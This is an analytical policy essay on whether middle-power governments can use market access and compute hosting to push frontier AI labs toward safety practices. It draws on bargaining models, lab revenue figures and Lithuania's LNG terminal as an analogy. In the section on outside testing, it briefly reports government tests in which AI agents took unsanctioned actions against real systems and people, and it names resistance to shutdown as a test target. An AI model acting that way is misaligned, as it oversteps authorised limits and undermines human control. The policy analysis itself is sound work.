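# Whether middle powers can use compute and market access to shape frontier lab safety

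## Who are the middle powers, and what could they ask of a frontier lab?

Frontier labs are the few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Most states have no frontier lab. They buy access to the models, host data centres or write rules for what the labs sell. The more influential of these states are called middle powers, and whether they can influence how safely the labs work is an open policy question. *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals from the philanthropic funder Astralis Foundation, offered about $10 million in autumn 2026 for work on how such states could help make AI safer.

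Japan's government could tell OpenAI that it may sell its next model to Japanese customers only if an outside team tests the model first. Canada's government could tell Anthropic that it may use a new data centre in Quebec only if it protects its models against theft to an agreed standard. The lab could comply, refuse and give up the Japanese market or the Quebec data centre, or ask the US government to intervene.

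Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that using middle powers' domestic law to constrain frontier development was always marginal and is now counterproductive, and that these states should focus on how people use AI at home. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) start from that critique in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, and think the published record is too thin to show whether he is right.

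### Where the line falls

"Middle power" is an old and disputed term in international relations. Writers on AI first narrowed it to the most advanced economies outside the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues instead define the group by its position in the AI economy, regardless of wealth. Under their definition, a middle power hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate how companies create models. But its market, regional influence or rule-making gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what developers must demonstrate. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on model providers that the researchers found. The term should also cover states that have influence because they host data centres or supply chips and chip-making machines. The European Union counts as one middle power, though it is a bloc.

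According to Schwab and colleagues, each of these states must govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". That is a little overstated, because a government can tax sales on its own territory and can refuse permission to sell there. Without the power to refuse, middle powers would have little leverage to discuss.

The researchers decide who hosts a frontier developer using a threshold from a Californian law, Senate Bill 53, which defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. At typical efficiency, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a month to do that much arithmetic. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put both companies below the threshold as of 30 July 2026. France and Canada therefore narrowly count as middle powers.

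A fixed compute threshold will not separate middle powers from leading ones for long. Computing power at the leading labs grows several-fold a year, so Mistral could pass 10^26 operations while remaining far behind the best American models. France would then no longer be a middle power by that definition, though its bargaining position would have hardly changed. Britain is hard to classify for a different reason. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014, for around $500 million according to Chatham House, the London think tank. Because the owner is American, the US government is best placed to give the lab orders. It is the lab's home government, and a party to nearly every bargain a middle power might try to strike.

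### Who leads, and who holds the chips

In December 2026 the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Estimates of how far the Chinese are behind depend on the measure. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the American lead at six to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper end. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, reports a performance gap of only around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

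Both measures can be right, because test scores have a ceiling. Two models can both score near the top of a test even though one handles harder work much better. The lag in months is easier to interpret for a government considering a substitute, because a buyer who switched to a Chinese model this month would get roughly the capability of last spring's American one.

Most of the world's compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, is in the United States. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research group Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes for itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. By these estimates, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, which is also Wang's figure.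 *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) counts three Chinese sites among the world's 60 largest AI data centres.

A government can host a data centre without controlling the chips inside it. A data centre in Finland, for example, may well be full of chips that belong to Microsoft or Google. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate is imprecise because the underlying data miss some chips and convert between chip types by their theoretical peak speed.

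The labs themselves often own very little compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five American developers was using in December 2025, measured as the number of H100 chips that would do the same work.

| Developer | Compute in use, H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | mostly rented |
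| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | mostly rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | parent company's |

The ranges overlap too much to rank the top two with any confidence, but the growth is clearer. OpenAI's computing power rose about seventeen-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 budget. A company growing that fast needs land and electricity wherever it can get them, including from some middle powers.

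### What a government could ask for

A safety condition is a safety practice that a state requires of a lab in return for letting it sell or build. Six practices cover most of what a government might want. They are listed here from least to most burdensome for the lab, and the order is a judgement about what it would have to give up for each.

1. A published risk policy. The lab writes down which dangerous abilities it will look for in a new model and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check that the document exists. Whether the staff follow it is much harder to see.

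2. Incident reports. The lab tells an authority when one of its models has contributed to serious harm, such as a death or lasting disruption to a power grid. A regulator can count the reports that arrive but has no count of the ones that should have. Existing rules also have holes: Schwab and colleagues found no duty to report near misses in the middle powers' rules, and no way to add up related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

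3. Outside testing before release. The lab hands the model to evaluators it does not control, who probe it for things like help with biological weapons, skill at hacking or resistance to shutdown. Here the state's own people can learn something first-hand, within the time and the depth of access that the lab allows. Such tests do turn things up. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

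4. Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and a thief who copies them has the model. Protecting them means restricting which employees can reach them and hardening the servers, and at the top end it means defending against a foreign intelligence service, which slows down the lab's own researchers. Auditors can inspect this if the lab lets them in. Without that, outsiders tend to find out about weak security after a theft, if they find out at all.

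5. Limits on internal use. A lab can put its strongest models to work on its own research before any customer sees them. A limit might forbid a model to work unsupervised on designing its successor, which is the stage that most worries Astralis Foundation. Almost nothing about it shows from outside. A country hosting the data centre could read the electricity meter, but the meter would not reveal what the model was doing.

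6. Delayed release. The lab holds back a finished model until testers have finished or defenders have had time to prepare. The lab loses revenue for as long as the delay lasts, and may lose its place to a rival. Checking is easy, since the product is either on sale or it isn't. But a government can impose a delay only on its own territory, where its own citizens go without. A worldwide delay is a far bigger request.

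So the most expensive item on the list is among the easiest to verify, and the one just before it is almost impossible to observe. To verify anything between these extremes, a government needs the companies to give it access, because, as Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power*, knowledge of what the models can and cannot do sits mainly inside the companies. Schwab and colleagues' comparison of twenty jurisdictions covers risk assessment, testing and incident reporting, but not the security of model weights or labs' internal use of their models.

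The practices also differ in how far their effects spread beyond the country that asks for them. Schwab and colleagues review the argument that a lab can satisfy a demanding country with paperwork alone, leaving the model identical everywhere. The opposing view is that real safety measures act on the model itself, and because customising a model for each country is expensive, a strict rule in one place becomes the practice everywhere. Which view is right seems to depend on the practice. A lab can write a risk policy or file incident reports for a single market, but it cannot sensibly secure its weights in one country while leaving another copy unguarded elsewhere.

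A condition also has to change what a lab would otherwise do. If OpenAI would have invited outside testers anyway, a law requiring them only commits it to continuing, which is useful but achieves much less than making a reluctant company start.

### Two levers, and a dependence that runs the other way

Market access is permission to sell or offer a model to users in a state's territory. Governments usually use this lever after a model has been built, and they can withhold only the revenue from their own users, so those with large markets can withhold more. The EU has gone furthest, with an AI Act that places duties on the developers themselves.

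Compute access is a lab's use of data centres, power, chips or chip-making equipment that a middle power hosts or supplies. A state can use this access as leverage before training starts, even over a model it never buys. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. The Gulf states have cheap energy, while Sweden, Finland and Canada have cold air that cuts the cost of cooling. Chatham House describes energy and climate as bargaining chips for such countries, and thinks energy could plausibly become the main bottleneck for AI by 2030.

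Compute is often a less direct lever than market access. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing power, a host government will often deal with a cloud company or a chipmaker, and only indirectly with the lab whose conduct it wants to change. Hosts also need outside help to build data centres. The United Arab Emirates is building one of the largest in the world, but it relies on Nvidia, OpenAI and the US government to do so.

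Compute and market access give a state leverage because the lab wants them. But the state also needs the lab's models, and this dependence can be mistaken for leverage. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all run on American models may be a valuable customer, but it would be badly hurt, from the first day, if it banned their sale or otherwise lost access to them. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. The wider that gap, the more a country gives up by turning a lab away. A country can also lose access without choosing to, as happened in June 2026, when the US government briefly cut off foreign access to Anthropic's leading models.

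Analysts disagree about how deep this dependence goes. Astralis Foundation expects reliable access to frontier AI to become a precondition for a functioning economy and for sovereignty, at least once AI does most cognitive work. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), argues that no state outside the United States and China can secure every layer of the technology, so other states can only choose between kinds of "managed dependency", but that capabilities good enough for most strategic purposes are available without a national frontier lab. A middle power can occasionally refuse a lab without serious harm if the Austrian view is right, but each year of progress makes refusal more damaging if Astralis is right.

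### Why energy is the comparison

States have been in this position before, with oil and gas. Since the 1973 oil shock, importers have depended on a small number of suppliers, some of them hostile, for essential fuel, and they have tried most of the obvious remedies. They built terminals and pipelines to reach a second seller, filled reserves, formed buyers' clubs and wrote rules for what could enter their markets. Each remedy has a counterpart in current proposals for AI. For example, the second seller is a Chinese or open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), and the reserve is a stock of chips or a national model. Fifty years of results can help show which of these remedies produce bargaining power and which only make a cut-off less painful.

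The comparison with energy importers is weak in several places. Gas from Norway burns much like gas from Russia, but a second-best model may fail at the task the buyer needs. Oil can be stored for decades, whereas a downloaded model still runs after a year but is behind the frontier by then. Many of the big energy exporters are states or state companies, so an importer faces one opponent, while a frontier lab is a private firm whose home government may want something quite different. Energy importers have also mostly asked for cheaper and more secure supply, and much less often for the supplier to change how it operates, as a government does when it demands outside testing.

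## When would a lab accept a safety condition, and when is the threat behind it credible?

Economists usually treat a sale between one large buyer and one large seller as a bargain over a surplus. If a cargo of gas is worth more to a country than it costs the exporter to supply, both gain from a deal and must agree how to split the gain. In *The Impact of Securing Alternative Energy Sources on Russian-European Natural Gas Pricing*, Hinchey uses a standard version of this idea, the asymmetric Nash bargaining model, to explain what Russia charged its European customers. The model works well for prices. Safety practices need a different calculation, which is easier to follow once the one for prices is clear.

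### How a second supplier lowers the price

Let v be what the supply is worth to the buyer and c what it costs the seller. Each side also has an outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. The buyer's outside option, d, could be the benefit of buying from someone else. The seller's, s, could be the profit from selling the same gas to another country. The buyer's bargaining weight, a, is a number between 0 and 1.

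At a price p, the buyer gains v − p and the seller gains p − c. Neither will accept less than its outside option, so the surplus they have to divide is v − c − d − s. The Nash solution is the price that maximises (v − p − d)^a × (p − c − s)^(1 − a). At that price the buyer gets its outside option plus a share a of the surplus, and rearranging gives

p = (1 − a)(v − d) + a(c + s)

Suppose v is 500, c is 200, neither side has an outside option, and they have equal bargaining power, so a is 0.5. The price is then 350. If a second supplier makes an offer that would leave the buyer 100 better off than having no gas, d rises to 100 and the price falls to 300, even if the buyer never buys from the second supplier.

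The seller's alternatives raise the price. If the seller could make 100 elsewhere and the buyer had no alternative, the price would be 400. If both had alternatives worth 100, it would be 350 again. If the two alternatives together were worth more than 300, there would be no deal, because no price would give both sides as much as they could get elsewhere.

The weak part of the model is the parameter *a*, because nobody can observe it directly and an analyst can always choose a value that makes the formula fit. Later bargaining theory ties the parameter to patience, so the side that loses less by waiting gets more. That doesn't settle much here, since a lab racing its rivals is impatient, and so is a health ministry whose hospitals already run on the lab's models.

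### From price to conduct

In theory, a buyer who can get a supplier to charge less (a price concession) can instead get it to change how it operates (a conduct change). The buyer with a second supplier could offer to keep paying 350 instead of 300 if the seller adopted a safety practice costing up to 50. The seller would be no worse off than if it had cut its price.

In practice, a government that wants a safety practice would be asking other people to give up the discount. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and Sacra's analyst profile, *Anthropic*, lists about 40 million smaller ones. The government doesn't negotiate these customers' bills, so it has no discount to trade away. Much of the benefit would also go to other countries. If Anthropic protects its model weights better, everyone is a little safer, including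 states that asked for nothing.

That leaves the government with a cruder tool, market access. A lab that cares only about profit will comply if

chance of exclusion × profit lost through exclusion > cost of complying

Suppose a lab would lose $2 billion in profit if a state excluded it from its market, and the lab thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this happening if it refuses a safety condition. Its expected loss from refusing is $400 million, so it would accept a reporting duty that costs $50 million. It would refuse to delay a release if the delay cost $3 billion, even if exclusion were certain, because exclusion would cost it only $2 billion.

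| Cost of the safety condition | Chance of exclusion needed before the lab complies |
|---|---|
| $50 million | above 2.5% |
| $400 million | above 20% |
| $1 billion | above 50% |
| $3 billion | no chance is high enough |

A more credible threat helps only with moderately burdensome conditions. A lab will accept the least burdensome ones even if it only faintly suspects that the government is serious, and it will refuse the most burdensome ones however serious the government is.

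The burden of complying is hard to estimate because it includes the precedent a lab sets. If OpenAI gives Japan's testers four weeks with a model before release, South Korea may ask for the same. The burden is much lighter if rivals have to comply too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing before it sold shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. If every lab in a market faces the same delay, each loses some sales, but none loses customers there to a rival that released on time.

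Mowshowitz also reads the filing as describing a business that depends on using AI to improve AI and would lose to its competitors if it stopped. If that is right, a strict limit on the internal use of models would wipe out nearly all of Anthropic's value, which is more than any middle power's market is worth to the company.

Labs do not act only to maximise profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of the people the company affects and a stated mission of responsible AI development, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its seven co-founders will also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so outside investors could not easily punish them for accepting a costly condition. Mowshowitz is sceptical about how far this goes, and thinks the filing plays down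 the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The mission probably makes Anthropic more willing to accept conditions it already half wants, but is unlikely to make it accept one that lets a rival overtake it.

### How much labs earn abroad

Anthropic's filings are the best public evidence of what a lab would lose. Its revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $16.956 billion, according to the amended filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

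There is much less evidence on revenue by region. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). This short newswire item on a Chinese financial site cites the company's IPO documents from before the public filing. It gives no figures for individual countries, so the table below assumes that the foreign share stayed at a third in 2026 and uses a hypothetical, fairly large middle power that accounts for a tenth of foreign sales.

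| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Outside the US, at one third | One country with a tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| Third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | $67.8 billion | $22.6 billion | $2.3 billion |

On these assumptions, the imagined country's market became about fifteen times more valuable to Anthropic in under two years, but its share of the company's revenue stayed at about 3 per cent. Dina reports that the five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or 5 per cent each on average. So Anthropic would lose more revenue if an average customer among those five left than if it lost the country's market. It also estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or terms supplied 5 to 7 per cent of revenue over the same months.

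The company would also lose less profit than revenue. Sacra puts Anthropic's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.863 billion, or 58 per cent of revenue. If that spending shrank in line with sales, losing $2.3 billion of revenue would cut profit by a little under $1 billion. If none of it shrank, because the company had already committed to pay for the machines and couldn't use them for anything else, profit would fall by closer to the full $2.3 billion.

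The lower figure looks closer at the moment because Anthropic is short of computing power. It spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs it significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. If it left a country, it could give the freed machines to other customers or drop some of its most expensive rentals, so the seller in the price formula has a good outside option. But Rijo reports about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. If demand falls behind that capacity, every foreign customer will matter more, and middle powers would have more influence through their markets than they do in the present shortage.

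The figure could arguably be much larger. Dina cites reports that the company hoped to list at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which makes sense only if investors expect profits far above today's. Three per cent of $1.5 trillion is $45 billion. A permanent ban might put that much at risk, though a lab would reasonably expect most bans to end within months.

There is less data on the other labs. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion, based on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. These figures are not split by region, but if a third of the revenue was foreign, as at Anthropic, it came to about $4.4 billion. Google's parent, Alphabet, reported revenue of $350 billion in its 2024 annual report, with about half of the total from outside the United States and 29 per cent from Europe, the Middle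 East and Africa. Most of that is advertising revenue, which a ban on Google's Gemini models would largely not affect, so a state that can fine the parent company can threaten far more than one that can only block the models.

The number of foreign users is a poor guide to what a lab stands to lose. In September 2025, nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude, Anthropic's model, came from outside the United States (Malay Mail, 2025). But subscriptions brought in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue that year, and most of it came from businesses. Heavy use by people who pay little mostly indicates how many voters a ban would annoy.

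### What a few months' delay costs

Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. If it were about to rise by the same amount again, and half of that rise depended on a new model, holding the model back everywhere for three months would cost about $2.7 billion in revenue. That is more than a year's sales in the imagined country, so the lab would rather leave that market. Holding the model back only in that country would cost about $90 million, which the lab would probably accept.

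Those sums leave out customers who switch to a rival and stay there. The evidence on this is mixed. Sacra finds that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as each new release changes which model is best, so a lab that falls behind can win the work back. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47 per cent in the third quarter from 144 per cent the quarter before. Mowshowitz attributes this largely to users' dislike of several of its models and to a strong competitor from OpenAI. Price cuts also reduced revenue by about $600 million, by Anthropic's estimate, and growth would normally slow after a quarter in which sales more than doubled. Still, revenue grew by nearly half in what Mowshowitz calls a rough patch, which suggests that a lab can survive a few months in second place. Its managers may disagree, particularly if they believe that whoever leads now will use AI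 to pull further ahead.

### When a state would carry out its threat

A threat is credible if the one who makes it would still have reason to carry it out after the other side has refused. For a government considering a ban, that means

gain from enforcing > value of the models lost + cost of retaliation

The gain from enforcing includes the danger avoided at home and the added credibility of the government's next threat. Suppose the government values these at $1 billion. If its economy would lose $600 million from going without the models, and it expects the United States to retaliate with tariffs costing $200 million, the total cost is $800 million and it enforces. If it expects the tariffs to cost $500 million instead, the total rises to $1.1 billion and it backs down. A lab that can make the same calculation will then refuse even the $50 million reporting duty, because the chance of exclusion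 has fallen to almost nothing. The 20 per cent in the earlier example was the lab's guess at the chance that the government would gain more than it lost by enforcing.

How much a country loses depends heavily on how many labs it bans. A ban on Anthropic alone would only inconvenience firms that already have an account with OpenAI, while Anthropic would lose all its sales in the country, so a government can make that threat quite convincingly. It can't threaten all three leading American labs at once as convincingly, because its firms would have to fall back on weaker models. The labs therefore have a shared interest in refusing together, although each would gain by complying while a competitor gets banned.

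Retaliation is a more serious problem. The US government may treat action against one American company as an attack on the whole industry and respond in an unrelated field such as cars or defence. It can also restrict the models themselves, as it briefly did in June 2026.

Smaller penalties are often more credible. A ministry could stop buying a lab's products for public offices, or refuse permission for one new model and leave the older ones on sale. These measures would hurt the lab less than a ban, but they would also hurt the country less, and a modest penalty that a government would impose can achieve more than a ban that nobody expects. About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, according to 东方财富网, so a ban would have to bind the cloud companies that resell its models. These companies have offices, data centres and other business in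 the country, which makes them easier to fine than a lab whose staff are in San Francisco.

### Who depends on whom

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) used this kind of imbalance to explain how Nazi Germany had gained such a hold over the smaller states of south-eastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's. Both countries gained from the trade, but only Germany could stop it without much harm to itself, which gave it political influence over Bulgaria. The imagined middle power is in roughly Bulgaria's position. It supplies 3 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, while its own firms may rely on three American labs for nearly all their advanced AI.

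Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), distinguished sensitivity, which is how badly a change hurts before anyone has had time to adapt, from vulnerability, which is how much it still hurts afterwards. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may suffer equally in the first weeks of an embargo, but if one can switch to its own coal within a year, it is much less vulnerable. Bargaining power comes mainly from low vulnerability. If a country banned a lab's models, the disruption on the first day would therefore matter less than whether hospitals and banks could run tolerably on other models six months later. The distinction also applies to the lab, which would lose sales at once but could replace many of them while compute is scarce.

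Trade shares miss some kinds of power. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), argue that many global networks run through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it and cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their best-known case is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use for international payments. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under EU law and American pressure, and Iran had no comparable alternative. A country needs both the hub and the legal means to control it. Most hubs in AI are American, but a few middle powers have one. The clearest case is the Dutch monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines.

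Opinions differ on how useful such positions are. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) assumes that middle powers do not control compute, model weights or access to the models. If American controls are tight, it advises them to become so embedded in a great power's supply chains that cutting them off would be too damaging to that power. A state in that position would have less retaliation to fear, so its threats would be more credible even if it never used its own chokepoint. Leicht is gloomier in *The Awareness Gap*. He lists Dutch export controls on chip-making machines and foreign rules that slow the labs' revenue among the things left-behind countries might try in desperation, and notes that the great powers would still have their home markets. About two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 revenue was American, which supports his point about home markets.

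### Making a threat believable

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that negotiators can make their threats more credible by limiting their own choices. A general who burns the bridge behind his army can't retreat, and the enemy knows it. A law can limit a government's choices in the same way. If a statute obliges a regulator to suspend a model whose developer has refused an inspection, ministers can truthfully tell the lab that the decision isn't theirs. The threat is more credible if the regulator has no responsibility for trade and so doesn't have to consider tariffs.

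But a parliament can amend a statute, and a lab may bet that it will. The other side can also make it hard for itself to back down. A lab could announce that it will never make a special version for one country, and the US government could forbid American companies to comply with certain foreign demands. If both sides have done this, the result is a ban that neither wanted.

Schelling also pointed out that a threat can work without being certain, provided that events might get out of everyone's control. An investigation is somewhat like this, because once a regulator opens one, courts, newspapers and opposition parties can all influence how it ends, and the government may find it awkward to stop. A big threat is also easier to believe when it is divided into small steps. A government needs less resolve at any one time to impose a fine that grows each week than to impose a total ban.

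Every threat also needs a promise that compliance will end the matter. A lab that expects each concession to bring a new demand has less reason to make the first one. This is a reason to write down exactly what a safety condition requires and for how long.

Leicht thinks most middle-power governments have not grasped how much they will come to need advanced AI, and that this makes them less willing to offer the concessions Washington wants. By Schelling's logic, a government that underestimates how much a ban would hurt its own country is more likely to impose one, so a lab should take its threats more seriously. Underestimating the harm is still a poor strategy, because the country would suffer it if the ban went ahead.

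### Threats that work without being carried out

When a threat succeeds completely, the target gives way and the penalty is never imposed. Earlier research had mostly looked at sanctions that governments actually imposed, and the best-known database, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, counts only about a third of those as successful. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner included American threats that ended before any sanction took effect, and found that these had won larger concessions. Imposed sanctions make economic pressure look weaker than it is because their targets had already decided that they could withstand them.

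But the bias can also run the other way and make threats look more effective than they are. Governments tend to avoid threats they expect the target to resist and to ask for things it can easily give, so a high success rate may reflect modest demands. Some targets would have changed course without a threat. Drezner's cases also involve the United States, whose market few countries can do without, so a middle power can't assume its own threats would work as well.

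His earlier book, *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), is more encouraging for countries on good terms with Washington. It argues that allies concede more than adversaries do because they worry less that a concession will be used against them in a later conflict. The paradox is that states are also more reluctant to threaten their allies. That reluctance could explain why a middle power had never banned an American model, even if threatening to do so would have worked.

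If no country has ever excluded a frontier lab, the labs may be complying because they fear exclusion, or they may be ignoring threats that no government will carry out, so counting bans can't show which is true. A more useful test is whether a lab made a burdensome change soon after a government demanded it, and whether rivals that faced no such demand made the same change.

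## Did finding a second gas supplier give importers bargaining power?

Until the end of 2014, Lithuania bought all its natural gas from Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled gas exporter. Its only import pipeline came from Russia through Belarus, and Gazprom owned 37.1 per cent of Lietuvos Dujos, which ran the country's gas network. Lithuania had almost no alternative to Gazprom, and it paid one of the highest prices in the EU. The Moscow Times (2014) reports a price of $488 per thousand cubic metres, against an EU average of $385 for Russian gas. In early 2014 Lithuania was paying 36 per cent more than the German border price, according to the Nordic Investment Bank's *Klaipeda LNG terminal* (2014), though Germany is much further from Russia.

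In July 2010 the Lithuanian government decided to build a terminal for liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. It chose a floating terminal, which is usually quicker and cheaper to build than one on land. The terminal, the *Independence*, is a 290-metre ship at the port of Klaipėda that turns the liquid back into gas and pumps it ashore. Lithuania signed the contract for the ship on 2 March 2012, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Lithuania Contracts for LNG Terminal*.

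Gazprom agreed to lower Lithuania's price in early May 2014, while a South Korean shipyard was finishing the ship. Accounts put the cut at 20 to 23 per cent, and Natural Gas World's *Standing Up to Gazprom* gives the new price as $370. The ship reached Klaipėda on 27 October and the terminal opened for business on 3 December, so Gazprom lowered its price about seven months before a competitor could deliver any gas. Lithuania had been asking for price talks for years without success, as Hyndle-Hussein notes in *Russia-Lithuania* (2014).

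Bargaining theory predicts roughly this, because a second seller can bring the price down before the buyer has bought anything from that seller. But $370 is close to what Gazprom was charging the average EU customer, so Lithuania had only got rid of a surcharge and was not getting cheap gas.

At full capacity the terminal could import almost 4 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas a year, well above the roughly 2.5 bcm Lithuania used in 2014. For the first twelve months the limit was 1.5 bcm, because the pipelines inland needed upgrading. Lithuania's only firm purchase was from Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company, for 0.54 bcm a year over five years, about a fifth of what the country needed. Gosling reports in *Lithuania seeks to steady political gas ship* (2015) that the terminal was running at 15 per cent of capacity in August 2015.

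### What the discount was worth

Mantas Bartuska, who ran the state-controlled company that operates the terminal, told Gosling that the terminal cost €60 million to €70 million a year and the discount was worth €200 million, so the project had already paid for itself. The €200 million is about right for one year if every customer in Lithuania got the full discount. A 20% discount on a price of $488 per thousand cubic metres, applied to 2.54 bcm, comes to about €190 million at 2014 exchange rates.

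The gain is much smaller on a stricter count. Lietuvos Dujos, which negotiated the price cut, supplied only around 40 per cent of the market. Hyndle-Hussein also reports that only about a third of the cut was a new concession, and the rest was compensation, backdated to 2013, for earlier overcharging.

| What counts as the discount | Approximate value per year |
|---|---|
| The full 20%, for the whole country | €190 million |
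| The full 20%, for Lietuvos Dujos's customers only | €75 million |
| The new concession only, for the whole country | €60 million |
| The new concession only, for Lietuvos Dujos's customers | €25 million |

In three of these four rows, the discount barely covered the terminal's cost or fell short of it. The comparison in the top row becomes fairer over a longer period, because Hyndle-Hussein expected the reduced price to be the maximum in the next contract.

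The cost is uncertain too. In *Reducing Energy Reliance*, Molis and Česnakas estimate that the project costs Lithuanian consumers €108 million a year, though they still consider it a financial success. A year after the ship arrived, gas from the terminal cost €32.82 per megawatt-hour, while Gazprom charged €17 to €18, according to LRT's *Klaipėda LNG Terminal one year on* (2015). For the volume in the Norwegian contract, that difference comes to about €85 million a year, some of which probably covers the terminal's lease and running costs. A Gazprom spokesman told Kanter in *Lithuania Offers Example of How to Break Russia's Grip on Energy* (2014) that if Lithuanians wanted to pay more to be less dependent, it was their business.

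Achema, a chemicals company that used about half of Lithuania's gas, refused to pay the terminal fee, and by 2015 it was in court over nearly €100 million in unpaid charges. Every gas user would benefit from a lower Gazprom price whether or not it had helped pay for the terminal, so each had a reason to leave the bill to others. Schulte (2019), in *Essays on Supply Diversification of the European Natural Gas Market*, thinks it unlikely that private investors would have financed the terminal.

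Schulte's chapter on Lithuania, written with Florian Weiser, shows why a state might sensibly commit to buying gas that costs more than Gazprom's. In their model, Gazprom can supply a thousand cubic metres for €70 and charges the monopoly price of €394. Lithuania promises to import a fixed amount of LNG whatever happens. This leaves Gazprom a smaller market, where it earns most by cutting its own sales by half the promised amount. If Lithuania commits to 0.44 bcm, Gazprom sells 0.22 bcm less, so the country's total supply rises by 0.22 bcm and the price falls for everybody.

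On the paper's numbers, the price falls by 7 per cent, to about €366. If LNG costs between €380 and €400, consumers gain about as much as the terminal's fixed costs of €65.3 million a year. If LNG costs more than €535, the promise to buy it leaves Lithuania worse off than under the monopoly. The long contract is also a commitment in Schelling's sense, because Lithuania has to pay for the Norwegian gas anyway, so Gazprom can't win that part of the market back by undercutting it.

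A 7 per cent cut is far less than Lithuania got. Gazprom may have feared that Lithuania would import much more than the minimum, which the terminal was easily large enough to allow, or it may have had other reasons to settle.

### The pattern across Europe

In a 2018 Energy Journal study, Hinchey examined whether countries that depended more on Russian gas generally paid more for it. Prices varied widely. Macedonia paid about 80 per cent more than the United Kingdom, according to *A Whole New World*, an earlier version of the study that used data from the International Energy Agency and the Russian newspaper Izvestia.

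The data follow a number of countries over several years, but comparing each country with itself as its circumstances change doesn't work well. Pipelines last for decades, so a country's dependence on Russian gas barely changes from one year to the next. Comparing countries with each other is risky too, because the dependent ones may differ in other ways that also affect the price.

Hinchey therefore uses a correlated random effects model, which adds variables for each country's averages over the whole period, such as its average dependence on Russia. This lets her estimate how price varies with long-run dependence while allowing for some of the lasting differences between countries. She finds that more dependent countries paid significantly more, as her bargaining model predicts.

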